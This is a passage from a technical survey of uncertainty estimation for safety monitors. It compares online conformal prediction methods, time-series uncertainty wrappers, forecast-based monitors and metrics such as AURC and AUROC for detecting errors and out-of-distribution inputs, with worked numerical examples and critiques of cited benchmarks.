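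The guarantee also allows misses to cluster. A run of 60 hits raises the working level from 0.1 to 0.4, so the system is using 60% intervals when a storm begins. It could then miss nine times in a row before the interval becomes infinitely wide. A smaller step size makes the intervals steadier but the response slower. With a step of 0.005, a level of 0.1 allows up to 23 consecutive misses. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (Sun and Yu, 2025) describes the same pattern in online conformal methods generally, with coverage failing when the data change and later intervals compensating for it.

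*Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) describes a fully adaptive version that runs several copies with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have performed well, so engineers don't have to choose one step size. The copies still can't update until the true value is known.

### Updating or predicting the errors

Ensemble batch prediction intervals (EnbPI) keep the target level fixed and update a sliding window of errors during operation, adding new errors and dropping the oldest. The method trains several models, each on a random resample of the training data. It calculates the error for each training example using only the models that were not trained on that example, so it needs no separate held-out set. The theory assumes that the errors have a stable distribution and that the dependence between them fades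 as they get further apart in time.

Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* that EnbPI responds slowly to sudden changes, because it updates the width of the interval but the models that supply the centre stay fixed after training. For example, if the wind becomes persistently 3 m/s stronger than the models predict, EnbPI has to widen the interval until it covers that error.

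Sequential predictive conformal inference (SPCI) uses a second model to predict the quantiles of the next forecast error from the most recent errors. If the last few forecasts were each about 3 m/s too low, SPCI can move the interval upwards as well as widen it. It also searches for the narrowest interval with the required coverage. For 90% coverage, this might run from the 2% to the 92% quantile. SPCI works only if the error pattern persists and the second model has enough data to learn it.

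### Conformal PID control

Conformal PID control borrows its method from the controllers that keep a boiler at a set temperature. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The method adjusts the interval's radius r, the distance from its centre to either end. In Oancea's notation:

rₜ₊₁ = base radius + k_P eₜ + k_I Σ eₛ + k_D (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

With a target miss rate of 0.1, the error signal e is 0.9 after a miss and −0.1 after a hit. The proportional term responds to the latest result, the integral term to the accumulated excess of misses, and the derivative term to a change from hit to miss or back.

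Suppose the base radius is 1.6 m/s, k_P is 0.5 and k_I is 0.1. Four of the last ten intervals missed, including the latest two, and the sum started at zero. The sum is now 4 × 0.9 − 6 × 0.1 = 3, and the next radius is 1.6 + 0.45 + 0.3 = 2.35 m/s. The derivative term is zero because the last two results were the same. Three misses in a row can make an ACI interval infinitely wide but would not do so here. However, the controller can still react only after the true value is known. Autocorrelated multi-step conformal prediction (AcMCP), a related controller that Sabashvili describes, adds a forecast of the next error, so it can widen the interval before a miss if the errors follow a predictable pattern.

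### How the methods compare

Sabashvili's January 2026 benchmark used more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries and industries. Every method corrected forecasts from AutoARIMA, an automatically fitted statistical model, up to 12 months ahead, with a coverage target of 90%. ACI, AcMCP and multi-step split conformal prediction met the target, as did ARIMA's own normal-theory intervals. EnbPI and SPCI fell short, SPCI by the widest margin. The version with a Bonferroni correction also met the target.

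The benchmark ranks intervals by the Winkler score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, so an interval from 6 to 10 scores 4 if the outcome is 9 and 24 if it is 11. Multi-step split conformal prediction came first, ARIMA's own intervals second and ACI third. The winning method simply computes a separate cutoff for each number of months ahead and updates the stored errors as new data arrive.

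A sales planner can rely on that ranking, but an engineer building a monitor should be more cautious. Sabashvili left out neural forecasters, used default settings and averaged coverage over all the series and horizons. Monthly sales data also don't show how well a method works when a fault occurs suddenly.

Oancea's comparison gives more attention to the worst cases. It covers 48 economic and financial series and includes conformal PID control and ACI. A strongly adaptive procedure, which combines several controllers that run for different lengths of time, produced the narrowest intervals. But its coverage was below the stated level on 20 series and fell to 75.0% on the worst. Oancea's own method gives more weight to past errors from similar conditions and also adjusts the working level. Its coverage on its worst series was 80.7%, but its intervals were wider. Oancea found that the weighting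 accounted for only a small part of the method's reliability.

### Anticipating changes

Some changes in a time series are predictable, such as the shift in electricity demand between day and night. Sun and Yu use this in Conformal Prediction for Time-series with Change points (CPTC). A model estimates the probability of each possible state, such as day or night. CPTC keeps separate past errors and a separate ACI level for each state, and uses them to build an interval for that state. It then combines the intervals of the most probable states until their total probability reaches 90%. If night has a probability of 95%, CPTC uses only the night interval. Near dawn, when the probabilities might be 60% and 40%, it combines both intervals, so the prediction interval can widen before the first miss.

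Sun and Yu tested CPTC on three simulated and three real datasets, with a target of 90% and test periods of only 60 to 300 steps. The widths below are in each dataset's own units.

| Dataset | ACI coverage | ACI width | SPCI coverage | CPTC coverage | CPTC width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, noisy observations | 89.8% | 3.85 | 87.1% | 90.2% | 3.71 |
| Bouncing ball, noisy motion | 89.4% | 2.27 | 89.2% | 90.5% | 1.76 |
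| System with three states | 89.9% | 6.40 | 84.9% | 95.0% | 2.45 |
| Road traffic | 90.0% | 27.81 | 84.4% | 92.4% | 7.92 |
| Electricity demand | 89.8% | 45.74 | 84.1% | 91.2% | 139.75 |
| Dancing bees | 86.3% | 4.79 | 79.2% | 92.6% | 0.79 |

Sun and Yu count any average coverage below 90% as invalid, so ACI fails on five datasets, but on four by less than 0.7 percentage points. A stronger argument for CPTC is that it spreads the misses more evenly. In their electricity example, ACI's intervals were too wide at night and too narrow at the changes between night and day. CPTC's intervals were much narrower than ACI's on the traffic and bee data but three times as wide on electricity, where widths varied enormously between series.

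CPTC's coverage hardly depends on correct state estimates. When Sun and Yu gave it wrong states half of the time, coverage on the first bouncing-ball dataset fell from 90.3% to 90.1%, and the intervals became 9% wider. The state model can predict only the kinds of change it represents, so a model of day and night gives no early warning of ice on a wind sensor. CPTC also adapts slowly when states change often, and its intervals were wider than SPCI's on series of 10,000 steps or more.

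### Classification over successive frames

A camera approaching a traffic sign captures it in many frames, and combining them can reduce both errors and uncertainty. However, the frames are not independent, so their error probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Two frames that each have a 10% chance of error may both be wrong more than 1% of the time, because dirt on the lens can spoil both in the same way. The same dependence affects an alarm rule that waits for several doubtful frames in a row.

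Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, developed the uncertainty wrapper, which estimates the chance of error without using information from inside the classifier. It measures quality factors, such as rain, darkness or a steamed-up lens, which indicate how difficult the input is, and scope factors, such as GPS position, which indicate whether the system is where it is meant to work. It uses a decision tree to divide the quality factors into groups of similar difficulty, then estimates the error rate in each group from held-out data.

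The wrapper returns an upper bound on that error rate instead of the observed rate. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) uses bounds with 99.9% confidence and at least 200 held-out examples per group. If the examples are independent, the standard binomial bound for a group with no errors would be 3.4% with 200 examples and 0.7% with 1,000. Engineers can read the tree to see why an input got its score, which they cannot do with a softmax probability.

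The 2023 version adds information from earlier frames. A tracker signals when a new sign appears and clears the memory. The system takes a majority vote over the labels so far, and the most recent label breaks ties. The wrapper then adds four measurements to the quality factors. Suppose the classifier reads the speed limit in five frames as 50, 50, 80, 50 and 50, with certainties of 80%, 90%, 60%, 90% and 95%:

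| Measurement | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of frames that agree with the vote | 4/5 |
| Number of frames | 5 |
| Number of different labels | 2 |
| Total certainty of the agreeing frames | 3.55 |

Groß and colleagues tested the method on photographs from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, with simulated rain, haze, dirt, blur and other problems. The error rate on single frames was 7.9%. Voting reduced it to 5.6% on average over sequences of ten frames, and to 3.7% at the tenth frame. Voting makes no difference in the first two frames, because ties go to the latest label.

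They used the Brier score to compare ways of estimating the uncertainty of the voted label. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct label), so lower is better.

| Uncertainty of the voted label | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Highest uncertainty of any frame | 0.0588 |
| Latest frame's uncertainty | 0.0498 |
| Product of the frames' uncertainties | 0.0490 |
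| Lowest uncertainty of any frame | 0.0481 |
| Time-series wrapper | 0.0356 |

The product had a better Brier score than the latest frame's uncertainty but was by far the most overconfident, which makes it dangerous to use in a monitor. The time-series wrapper showed no measurable overconfidence. It assigned its lowest bound, an error rate of 0.72%, to 65.9% of cases. That bound was less than half the single-frame wrapper's lowest bound and applied to almost twice as many cases. Two of the four new measurements, the share of agreeing frames and their total certainty, were enough to match the best score.

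The bounds are less reliable than their 99.9% confidence level implies. The calibration data came from 392 image sequences, each repeated under 28 simulated conditions, which means many examples show the same sign. A bound that treats these examples as independent will be too low. The test images used the same weather simulation as the calibration images, so the results don't show that the bounds hold in real rain.

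### Forecasts as monitors

A forecaster can also act as the monitor by predicting a safety measure, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and comparing the prediction with a limit. This warns the system before a violation. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) tested four neural forecasters in this role in case studies from aviation and driving. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network that outputs quantiles, predicted imminent violations most accurately.

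Calibration matters here because the limit is fixed. Suppose the forecast deviation from the lane centre is 0.5 m and the limit is 0.9 m. If the forecast error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the chance of crossing the limit is 2.3%. If the correct standard deviation is 0.4 m, the chance is 16%, so a monitor that assumed 0.2 m would underestimate the risk by a factor of about seven.

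Ahmed, Roza and Mata (2025), in *Temporal Multimodal Probabilistic Transformers for Safety Monitoring in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built TMPT, a safety monitor for lane keeping. It reads sequences of sensor and control data and forecasts lane deviation with separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties. They compared 24 variants, all in CARLA, a driving simulator that doesn't reproduce every problem of a real road. After calibration, the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) was below 3%. Uncalibrated variants had narrower distributions but were overconfident when wrong. Ensembles were more robust but needed much more computation.

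Many safety requirements cover a period of time, for example "stay at least 2 m from every obstacle for the next three seconds". Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. It assigns them a robustness value, which *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) describes as the amount the signal can change before the requirement switches between satisfied and violated. For the distance rule, robustness is the smallest predicted distance minus 2 m, so predicted distances of 6, 4 and 3 m give 1 m. A negative value means a violation.

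When predictions are uncertain, robustness is an interval. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (2024) computes this interval from the lower and upper ends of the predictions, in case studies on diabetes management and semi-autonomous driving. Suppose the three distances lie in the intervals 5 to 7, 3 to 5 and 1.5 to 4.5 m. Subtracting the required 2 m from the smallest lower end, 1.5 m, and the smallest upper end, 4.5 m, gives a robustness between −0.5 and 2.5 m. The average prediction is safe, but the interval includes negative values, so a conservative monitor would raise an alarm.

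As with whole paths, the robustness interval may not have 90% coverage even if each distance interval does. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (2022) therefore calibrates robustness directly. Every simulated path has one true robustness value and one predicted value, so ordinary conformal prediction can guarantee coverage for the requirement as a whole. The guarantee holds only if new paths come from the same process as the simulated ones.

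*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) drops that condition by using adaptive conformal prediction on the robustness value. This can make the intervals very wide on unfamiliar inputs, so the method also keeps training the predictor during operation. Its guarantee still depends on feedback, and the true robustness over the next three seconds is known only after they have passed. If the first badly wrong forecast concerns a collision, the correction comes too late to prevent it.

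## How well uncertainty finds wrong predictions

To test whether an uncertainty score finds errors, engineers sort labelled predictions from most to least confident and look at where the errors are. In a useful ordering most errors are near the end, where a monitor rejects first. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and gets the 4th, 8th and 10th wrong:

| Predictions accepted | Errors among them | Error rate |
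|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Top 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Top 7 | 1 | 14% |
| Top 8 | 2 | 25% |
| All 10 | 3 | 30% |

Rejecting more predictions usually lowers the error rate but can raise it. Cutting the accepted predictions from seven to four removes three correct answers but keeps the error at place 4, so the error rate rises.

### The risk-coverage curve, its area and AUROC

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted predictions (the risk) against the acceptance rate (the coverage). It shows how many predictions a system can use without exceeding a given error rate. With a limit of 15%, the classifier above can use seven of its ten predictions.

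The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all acceptance rates, so lower is better. For the ten predictions it is 15.3%. It would be 6.5% if the three errors had the highest uncertainty, and about 30% if the order were random.

AUROC, which earlier sections used for unfamiliar inputs, can also measure how well an uncertainty score finds errors. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Three errors and seven correct predictions make 21 pairs. The errors at places 4, 8 and 10 are more uncertain than three, six and seven of the correct predictions, respectively. The score orders 16 of the 21 pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 76%.

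AUROC can improve when a classifier gets worse. Suppose the classifier also gets the 9th prediction wrong and nothing else changes. With four errors and six correct predictions, the score now orders 21 of the 24 pairs correctly, so the AUROC rises to 88%. It rises because the extra error is easy to find, which improves the average. AURC correctly gets worse, rising from 15.3% to 17.4%.

AURC has the opposite weakness, because an accurate model can score well on it even when its uncertainty score is useless. *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares two imaginary classifiers that predict share prices. One is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence. The other is right 40% of the time, and reports 60% confidence when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. The first has the better AURC, at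 5% against 23%, but the second has a perfect AUROC of 100% against 50%. An investor using the second classifier could avoid ever losing money by trading only when it reports 60% confidence, but it would be little use in a car, which would have to reject 60% of its camera images.

If the application requires a certain accuracy, Galil and colleagues recommend comparing classifiers by the acceptance rates at which they reach it. Without such a requirement, it is best to report accuracy, AUROC and the whole curve, because two curves can cross, and then no single number ranks the classifiers for every use.

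### The softmax score as a baseline

Galil and colleagues applied these measures to 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, using the top softmax probability as the confidence score. They mainly found that the choice of network and training method makes a large difference. One vision transformer reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images it was most confident about. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not exceed 95% at any acceptance rate, although it was more accurate overall than another transformer that could exceed 95%. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate another's outputs, improved AUROC more than any other training technique in the study, even when the imitated network had poor uncertainty estimates.

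Uncertainty estimates from larger or more accurate networks were not reliably better at identifying wrong predictions. Within one family of architectures, AUROC could rise with size while calibration got worse, and in another family the reverse happened. The researchers could not explain why some vision transformers did so well and others, trained on similar amounts of data, did not.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared confidence scores rather than networks. Separate research communities had developed these scores for detecting misclassified images, detecting unfamiliar images and selective prediction, and had rarely compared them. The team tested the scores on six datasets, with image corruptions, new subtypes of known classes and new classes. No published method beat the softmax probability across this range of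 failures, whether that probability came from one pass or was averaged over dropout passes.

Some methods did best in particular conditions. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis distance had a worse AURC than softmax on ordinary test images (2.1% against 1.4%), but a better one when the researchers added images of new classes from CIFAR-10 (21.9% against 23.8%). Other methods did not transfer to new data. ConfidNet, an extra network trained to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, was proposed for small photographs. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, its AURC was 14.3%, compared with 6.2% for softmax.

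The ConfidNet results also show how AUROC can mislead. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a better AUROC than softmax averaged over dropout passes, but a worse AURC (7.3% against 6.7%, where lower is better), because training with dropout had made the classifier more accurate. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main measure for finding failures because avoiding an error helps a system as much as catching one.

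They also found a numerical fault that affects many softmax baselines. Softmax probabilities very close to 1 round to exactly 1 when stored in the usual 32 bits. With two classes, logit differences of 20 and 30 both become 100% confidence, so the score can't rank the two predictions. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 86% with 32-bit numbers and 95% with 64-bit numbers. Computing the softmax in 64 bits can fix this, as can first dividing the logits by a temperature above 1.

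### Errors and unfamiliar inputs in the *probly* benchmark

A newer comparison, the *probly* benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about errors and a different one about unfamiliar inputs. It fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with each of 23 methods and with no modification, three times each. To find errors, it ranked the test images by total uncertainty where a method defines one and measured the average accuracy over all rejection rates, which is one minus AURC. To find unfamiliar images, it used epistemic uncertainty and AUROC. The "near" sets contain objects similar to the ImageNet classes, and the "far" sets contain textures and photographs of plants and animals. Higher is better in every column:

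| Method | Errors: average accuracy | Near OOD: AUROC | Far OOD: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 93.5% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| Credal Bayesian networks | 93.4% | 80.0% | 82.3% |
| Credal ensembling | 93.1% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Credal wrapper | 93.0% | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| Variational Bayesian network | 93.0% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 92.8% | 68.1% | 79.8% |
| Single unmodified network | 92.7% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
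| Credal relative likelihood | 92.7% | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| MC dropout | 92.1% | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| Laplace approximation | 91.6% | 78.5% | 82.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 91.4% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| BatchEnsemble | 91.2% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| Evidential network | 90.7% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| SNGP | 89.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Posterior network (also evidential) | 87.9% | 54.7% | 56.4% |

The deep ensemble was only 0.8 percentage points better than the single network at rejecting errors, with an average error rate of 6.5% instead of 7.3%, and it took about 25 hours to train instead of three. Part of the gain may come from better predictions rather than a better ordering of them by uncertainty, since averaging several networks tends to improve accuracy and the measure depends on both. The two evidential methods were 2 and 4.8 points worse than the single network.

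On far OOD images, the deep ensemble, the Laplace approximation and four of the credal methods beat the single network by 4 to 5 points. On near OOD images, the deep ensemble was only slightly better than the single network, while the four credal methods still beat it by 2 to 3 points.

Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles as a single method for all tasks, and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty when computation is limited. The table supports the first recommendation better than the second. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty matched the single network at detecting errors and was slightly better at detecting far OOD images, but it was almost 10 points worse on near ones. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network, it beat the single network in all three tests.

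The formula for the uncertainty score matters as well as the method. Replacing entropy with a simpler measure based on the top probability lowered BatchEnsemble's AUROC on one of the near OOD sets from 82% to 55%. The epistemic part of this simpler measure is exactly zero whenever all ensemble members choose the same class, even if one gives it 99% and another 51%.

In their results, the choice of measure sometimes matters for rejecting errors, although they describe it as nearly irrelevant. Switching measures lowered the average error rate from 9.8% to 7.5% for networks with several output heads, and from 8.4% to 7.8% for the Laplace approximation. Both reductions are at least about as large as the ensemble's lead over the single network. A method can therefore rank poorly in the table more because of the measure than because of its networks.

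The benchmark's results for temperature scaling also differ from those of the 2023 study. Galil and colleagues found that it improved AUROC for most of their networks, but in the benchmark it lowered the average accuracy from 92.7% to 91.4%. The fitted temperature may explain the difference, because in the 2023 study networks with a value below 1 tended to improve and those with a value above 1 tended to get worse. Engineers should therefore check how temperature scaling affects the ordering of predictions by uncertainty, as well as calibration.

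### Testing the link between uncertainty and error in regression

The simplest way to test a regressor's uncertainty is to treat every prediction whose error exceeds a chosen tolerance as wrong, then use the same measures as for classifiers. Another way is to compute the typical error among accepted predictions at each acceptance rate.

Suppose a wind forecaster's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s on half of the days and 3 m/s on the rest, and the forecaster reports the correct standard deviation each day. Accepting every forecast gives a root mean squared error of 2.24 m/s, and rejecting the more uncertain half lowers it to 1 m/s. If errors above 2 m/s count as mistakes, rejecting that half also lowers the share of mistakes among accepted forecasts from 28% to 5%. But about half of the rejected forecasts were within 2 m/s, even though the reported uncertainties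 were correct.

Many studies instead report the rank correlation between the stated uncertainty and the absolute error. Even a forecaster that states its uncertainty perfectly scores below 1, because the uncertainty describes a range of possible errors and each forecast has only one. A forecast with twice the standard deviation of another has the larger error only 70% of the time. The wind forecaster's rank correlation is 0.51, and stating its uncertainty better could not raise it. Rank correlations can therefore be compared between methods on the same data, but not between datasets.

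The best rank correlation that Choi and colleagues reported for depth estimates, 0.54, may be close to the best possible for that task or far below it. On the semiconductor wafers, the deep ensemble's correlation of 0.12 was clearly poor, because their own method reached 0.76.

Rank correlation also ignores the scale of the uncertainty. If the wind forecaster's stated uncertainties were 0.1 and 0.3 m/s, its correlation would still be 0.51, although its intervals would be far too narrow. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE), which compares stated and actual errors within groups, would be 900%, because the actual errors are ten times the stated ones.

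Recent regression studies measure different parts of the link between uncertainty and error. Ahmed et al. reported ENCE, while Tangsali et al. measured both interval coverage and how well uncertainty ranks errors. Wizgall et al. compared each uncertainty estimate with its true value, which removes the ceiling on the correlation but is possible only when researchers know how the outcomes are generated. For a monitor, the most direct test is the error among accepted predictions, and ENCE can be used to check any threshold stated in physical units.

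### Learning from past errors

Engineers can train a second model to predict errors instead of thresholding a score designed for another purpose. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, AAAI 2026) does this for medical images. It runs an ensemble on held-out images and records which predictions are wrong. A small network then learns to estimate the chance of an error from the averaged prediction's top probability and entropy. At test time, the system refers a case to a doctor if the estimated chance exceeds a threshold.

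The team tested this gate on twelve sets of CT, MRI and X-ray images and reported that its AURC was, on average, 68% lower than that of an ordinary confidence threshold. With five ensemble members, AURC fell from 2.2% to 0.4% on one set of scans for bleeding in the skull, and from 0.58% to 0.20% on CT scans for COVID-19.

These gains need independent confirmation. The paper calls the entropy a measure of disagreement, but the entropy of an averaged prediction combines disagreement with noise. With two classes, the top probability also determines the entropy, so the gate receives the same information as the threshold it replaces. The gate could then improve the ranking only by placing some less confident predictions above some more confident ones.

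Some of the test sets are also small. On a second set of head scans, the published percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 images. If so, the confidence threshold rejected five images and the gate rejected two, and each accepted two wrong predictions. The gate's advantage is then three fewer referrals, which another sample of that size could easily reverse.

### Objects that a detector misses

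An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score. If it misses a pedestrian, there is no box and so no score to compare with a threshold. A monitor that uses only these scores can therefore catch false detections but not missed objects. To detect misses, a monitor has to assess the image as a whole.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, train such a monitor for the detector YOLOv8. They run YOLOv8 on about 64,000 labelled photographs containing people and mark a photograph as unsafe if the detector misses anyone. A person counts as found if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

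The monitor compares two descriptions of each image, one from the detector's internal features and one from DINO, a general image model trained without labels. Two small networks turn the descriptions into vectors of 64 numbers, and training makes the vectors point in similar directions for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5% of the safe images in a validation set.

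On 2,693 test photographs, the person detector alone found 64.3% of the people. On the photographs the new monitor accepted, the person detector found 84.5%. When three out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors that used the person detector's own features chose which photographs to accept, it found 65.1% to 65.5%, hardly better than accepting everything. Their AUROC for separating safe from unsafe photographs was at most 54%, compared with 93% for the new monitor. Detectors often miss small or half-hidden people in ordinary photographs, which need not be unusual in any way.

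Most of the advantage seems to come from training on actual failures and combining the two sources of features. When the researchers replaced the angle with an ordinary small network trained on the same features and labels, the result fell by less than a point, to 83.7%. A version using only DINO's features reached 69.1%.

The detector still missed 15.5% of the people in accepted photographs, which is a large remaining risk. The share of people found can also be high because many crowded scenes were rejected, so a user needs to know the total rejection rate as well as the share of safe images rejected.

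The monitor helped much less on other kinds of images. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar domains, including cartoons and sketches, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2% on average. In their conclusion, Zimmermann and colleagues claim 85% for new domains too, which their results contradict. They also point out that running DINO alongside the detector adds considerable delay, which they did not measure.

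### What confident errors have in common

Errors with low uncertainty scores are the most dangerous for a monitor, because no reasonable threshold rejects them. They usually occur when the evidence the network uses points clearly to the wrong answer. Common causes are wrong labels, shortcuts and mistakes that all ensemble members share.

The effect of wrong training labels on uncertainty depends on whether the errors are random or consistent. If annotators mislabelled images at random, the network can learn that the labels are noisy and assign more uncertainty to its predictions. If they consistently labelled one kind of vehicle as another, the network learns the wrong label and predicts it with high confidence.

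Wrong labels in the test set make the uncertainty score look worse than it is. Suppose 50 predictions are counted as errors, but 20 of them are correct predictions with wrong labels. If the score has an AUROC of 90% on the 30 real errors and ranks the other 20 like any correct prediction, the measured AUROC will be (30 × 90% + 20 × 50%)/50 = 74%. It helps to inspect the most confident errors by hand before concluding that the score is poor.

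A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. If every boat in the training photographs is on water, a network can learn to recognise boats by the water. It may then label a car on a flooded road as a boat with 99% confidence. A test set collected in the same way contains no flooded roads, so testing on it won't reveal the error or the misplaced confidence.

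The members of an ensemble trained on the same photographs will probably learn the same shortcut and then agree on the wrong answer. A gate like the one from Nguyen Hong and colleagues can't solve this problem. If ten of 1,000 predictions with the same top probability and entropy are wrong, the gate assigns all 1,000 a 1% chance of error.

Finding these errors requires information that the original confidence does not contain. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) adds such information for models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. Such a model may confidently label an Alaskan dog as a husky because the image closely matches the word. The paper's method also compares the image with labelled images of huskies. It fits a multivariate normal distribution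 to the image features of each class and measures how typical the new image is of the predicted class. The final score is the average of this result and the usual softmax probability.

On five datasets, the combined score raised AUROC by 4% to 23% over the next best method, and ten labelled images per class were enough to beat earlier methods. Several methods that model uncertainty in the match between image and text did worse than plain softmax. The combined score can catch a dog wrongly classified as a husky if its features match the word "husky" but not the husky photographs. Because the score uses the same image features as the classifier, it will miss the error if those features match both. Catching that error requires a model with different features, another sensor or a person who checks the result.

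## How well uncertainty finds unfamiliar inputs

A photograph can be unfamiliar to a classifier because it looks different from the training photographs or because it shows something they don't. Uncertainty scores respond differently to these two cases, and a score that is good at detecting unfamiliar inputs is not always good at detecting errors.

### Changed appearance and changed content

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the correct labels stays the same. In work on images, the term usually means a change in appearance, such as fog or a new camera. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the classifier has no label for. A cat-and-dog classifier can still be right about a cat in fog, but any label it gives an aeroplane is wrong. A monitor should therefore reject every image of a new class, but rejecting every foggy image would discard correct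 predictions.

New classes can be near to the training data or far from it. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for comparing detectors on the same data, defines near OOD images as differing from the training images only in content. Far OOD images also look obviously different. The table shows the test sets that Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, take from this benchmark:

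| Training images | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, small photographs of other objects | handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, places |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, 49,000 images in 980 categories, and NINCO, 5,879 hand-picked images | iNaturalist (plants and animals), textures, OpenImage-O |

Researchers usually test changed appearance by adding noise, blur or fog to ordinary test images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) also evaluates detectors in a "full-spectrum" setting, where a good detector should reject new classes but accept known classes whose appearance has changed.

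### The false-alarm rate at 95% detection

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a monitor uses only one. Many papers therefore also report FPR95, the share of familiar inputs that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Some papers reverse the roles. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and reports the share of unfamiliar inputs that are also accepted.

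Suppose the uncertainty scores of familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and those of unfamiliar inputs around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is high, at 92%, but FPR95 is 36% under either definition. If the unfamiliar scores have a standard deviation of 2 instead, FPR95 is 90% under the first definition and 43% under the second. FPR95 figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same definition.

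### How calibration decays as corruption grows

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran an early large comparison of uncertainty methods on test data that differed from the training data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortions grew stronger.

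Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly distorted images, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose sharply under stronger distortion. A single temperature doesn't change with the level of distortion. If fog lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% but average confidence only from 90% to 80%, a classifier that was calibrated on average becomes overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Ensembles of ten networks were the most accurate and best calibrated under strong distortion, and ensembles of five achieved most of the gain. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better than the originals under medium or strong distortion, so size alone does not explain the ensembles' advantage.

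The networks were also tested on images of new classes. With most methods, networks trained on handwritten digits were highly confident about images of letters. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were given images of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of all the methods, despite its poor calibration under strong distortion. A method's performance on distorted images is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle new classes.

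These networks date from 2019, and newer networks do not all lose calibration in the same way. In 2025, for example, Hekler and colleagues tested some classifiers that were underconfident.

### Near and far inputs in recent tests

*OpenOOD v1.5* tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. According to Li, Sha and colleagues, its results show that no method is consistently best on every measure, and that existing methods detect far out-of-distribution images better than near ones.

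At a fixed threshold, even large pretrained networks can miss many unfamiliar images. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 networks on three sets of unfamiliar images. One of them, ImageNet-OOD, contains classes from a larger version of ImageNet that do not overlap with the 1,000 training classes. The table shows how many unfamiliar images a threshold on softmax probability accepted when it accepted 95% of familiar ones:

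| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 66% | 70% |
| ViT-G/14, pretrained with DINOv2 | 56% | 48% | 45% |

The average over all networks and datasets was 66.5%. The second network in the table is very large and was pretrained on images from across the internet, but it still accepted more than half of the new classes. Using the largest logit instead of the softmax probability lowered its acceptance rate on ImageNet-OOD from 56% to 45%.

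Some of the progress with large networks may also be overstated. Networks were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images when their pretraining had included the larger version of ImageNet, which contains the supposedly new classes. Those results therefore don't show how well the networks would detect objects that were absent from their training data.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

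Li, Lu and colleagues argue that a better formula can't fix these failures, because the scores measure the wrong quantity. A detector should estimate the odds that an input x came from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, these odds are proportional to:

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

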